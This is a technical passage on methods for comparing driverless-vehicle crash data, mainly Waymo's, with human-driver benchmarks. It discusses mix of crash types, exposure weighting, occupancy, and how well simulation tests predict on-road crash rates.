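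Most operators publish too little mileage to calculate a crash rate. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) therefore compares the mix of crash types, which requires no mileage and can include every operator that files federal reports. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times as large for driverless vehicles as for human drivers. For single-vehicle crashes, the ratio was 0.19 to 0.56. A share can mislead if readers take it for a rate. Front-to-rear crashes make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes but only about a sixth of those expected at the human rate, even though Waymo has half as many front-to-rear injury crashes per mile as human drivers.

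The human benchmark depends on how driving in different places is weighted. Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco, while Teoh and colleagues found 1.27. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most, and corrects for the 32% of injury crashes that people do not report. That correction raises the rate by a factor of about 1.5. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from location, since Teoh and colleagues averaged over the whole urban area. In San Francisco, the estimated reduction in injury crashes is 90% with Waymo's method and 76% with theirs, but across all cities the estimates are 82% and 81%.

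### What the crash data leave unknown about the planner

These figures describe the whole service, so a low crash rate may come from good sensors, a cautious choice of streets, remote staff who help the cars in uncertain situations, or the planner. The earlier comparisons did not test the system in Waymo's cars, so Waymo's record cannot confirm their scores. Even for Waymo's own planner, the data combine many software releases. Waymo added about 100 million miles, over a third of the total, in the first half of 2026, and an improvement or a fault in one release could be hard to detect in the combined figures.

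Neither source gives crash rates by traffic density or number of lanes, because data on how many miles were driven in each condition are missing for both human drivers and automated cars. Teoh and colleagues found that 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of the human ones, but without mileage by time of day, nobody can tell whether Waymo's cars crash at a higher rate at night or drive more then. A count of crashes in dense traffic would have the same problem.

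Injury rates also depend on how many people are in the car. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty, and Jang estimates that occupancy accounts for about 42% of the gap in how often driverless and human crashes injure someone. Airbag deployments do not depend on occupancy in this way, and Waymo's rate for those is also 82% below the benchmark, so empty cars cannot explain the whole difference.

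### Comparing simulated results with the road

A correlation between two simulated tests, such as the 0.89 that Cao and colleagues found, is not evidence that either test agrees with real driving. Waymo came closer to real driving by reconstructing fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulating its own system in place of one of the drivers. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the one who had to respond. Because people failed in these situations, they are a good test of whether the system avoids human mistakes. However, they include none of the mistakes that only an automated car would make, and they do not test whether the simulator predicts the system's actual crash rate.

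To compare simulation with the road directly, researchers would predict the rate of some event for one software release from simulation and exposure data, then count that event on the road. Crashes are too rare to give a precise answer quickly. If the simulation predicts two crashes per million kilometres and the fleet drives five million, the expected number is ten, but any count from 4 to 17 would be consistent with that prediction. Hard braking and near misses are more frequent and would allow a more precise check, provided the simulator and the car record them by the same rule. Comparing each type of event separately would also show whether errors in the simulator cancel out in the total.

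Crash counts suggest that planners cause a larger share of their crashes in simulation than on real roads. In the reactive simulation by Li and colleagues, planners caused 139 collisions and were not at fault in 9. On real roads, Waymo's cars were hit from behind in 13 two-vehicle crashes and ran into the car ahead in 2. Much of this contrast is due to large differences in quality between the planners. But as a planner improves, a larger share of its remaining crashes will come from other people's errors, and simulated drivers who follow simple rules make few such errors. A simulator could therefore rank weak planners correctly but predict a good planner's crash rate poorly.
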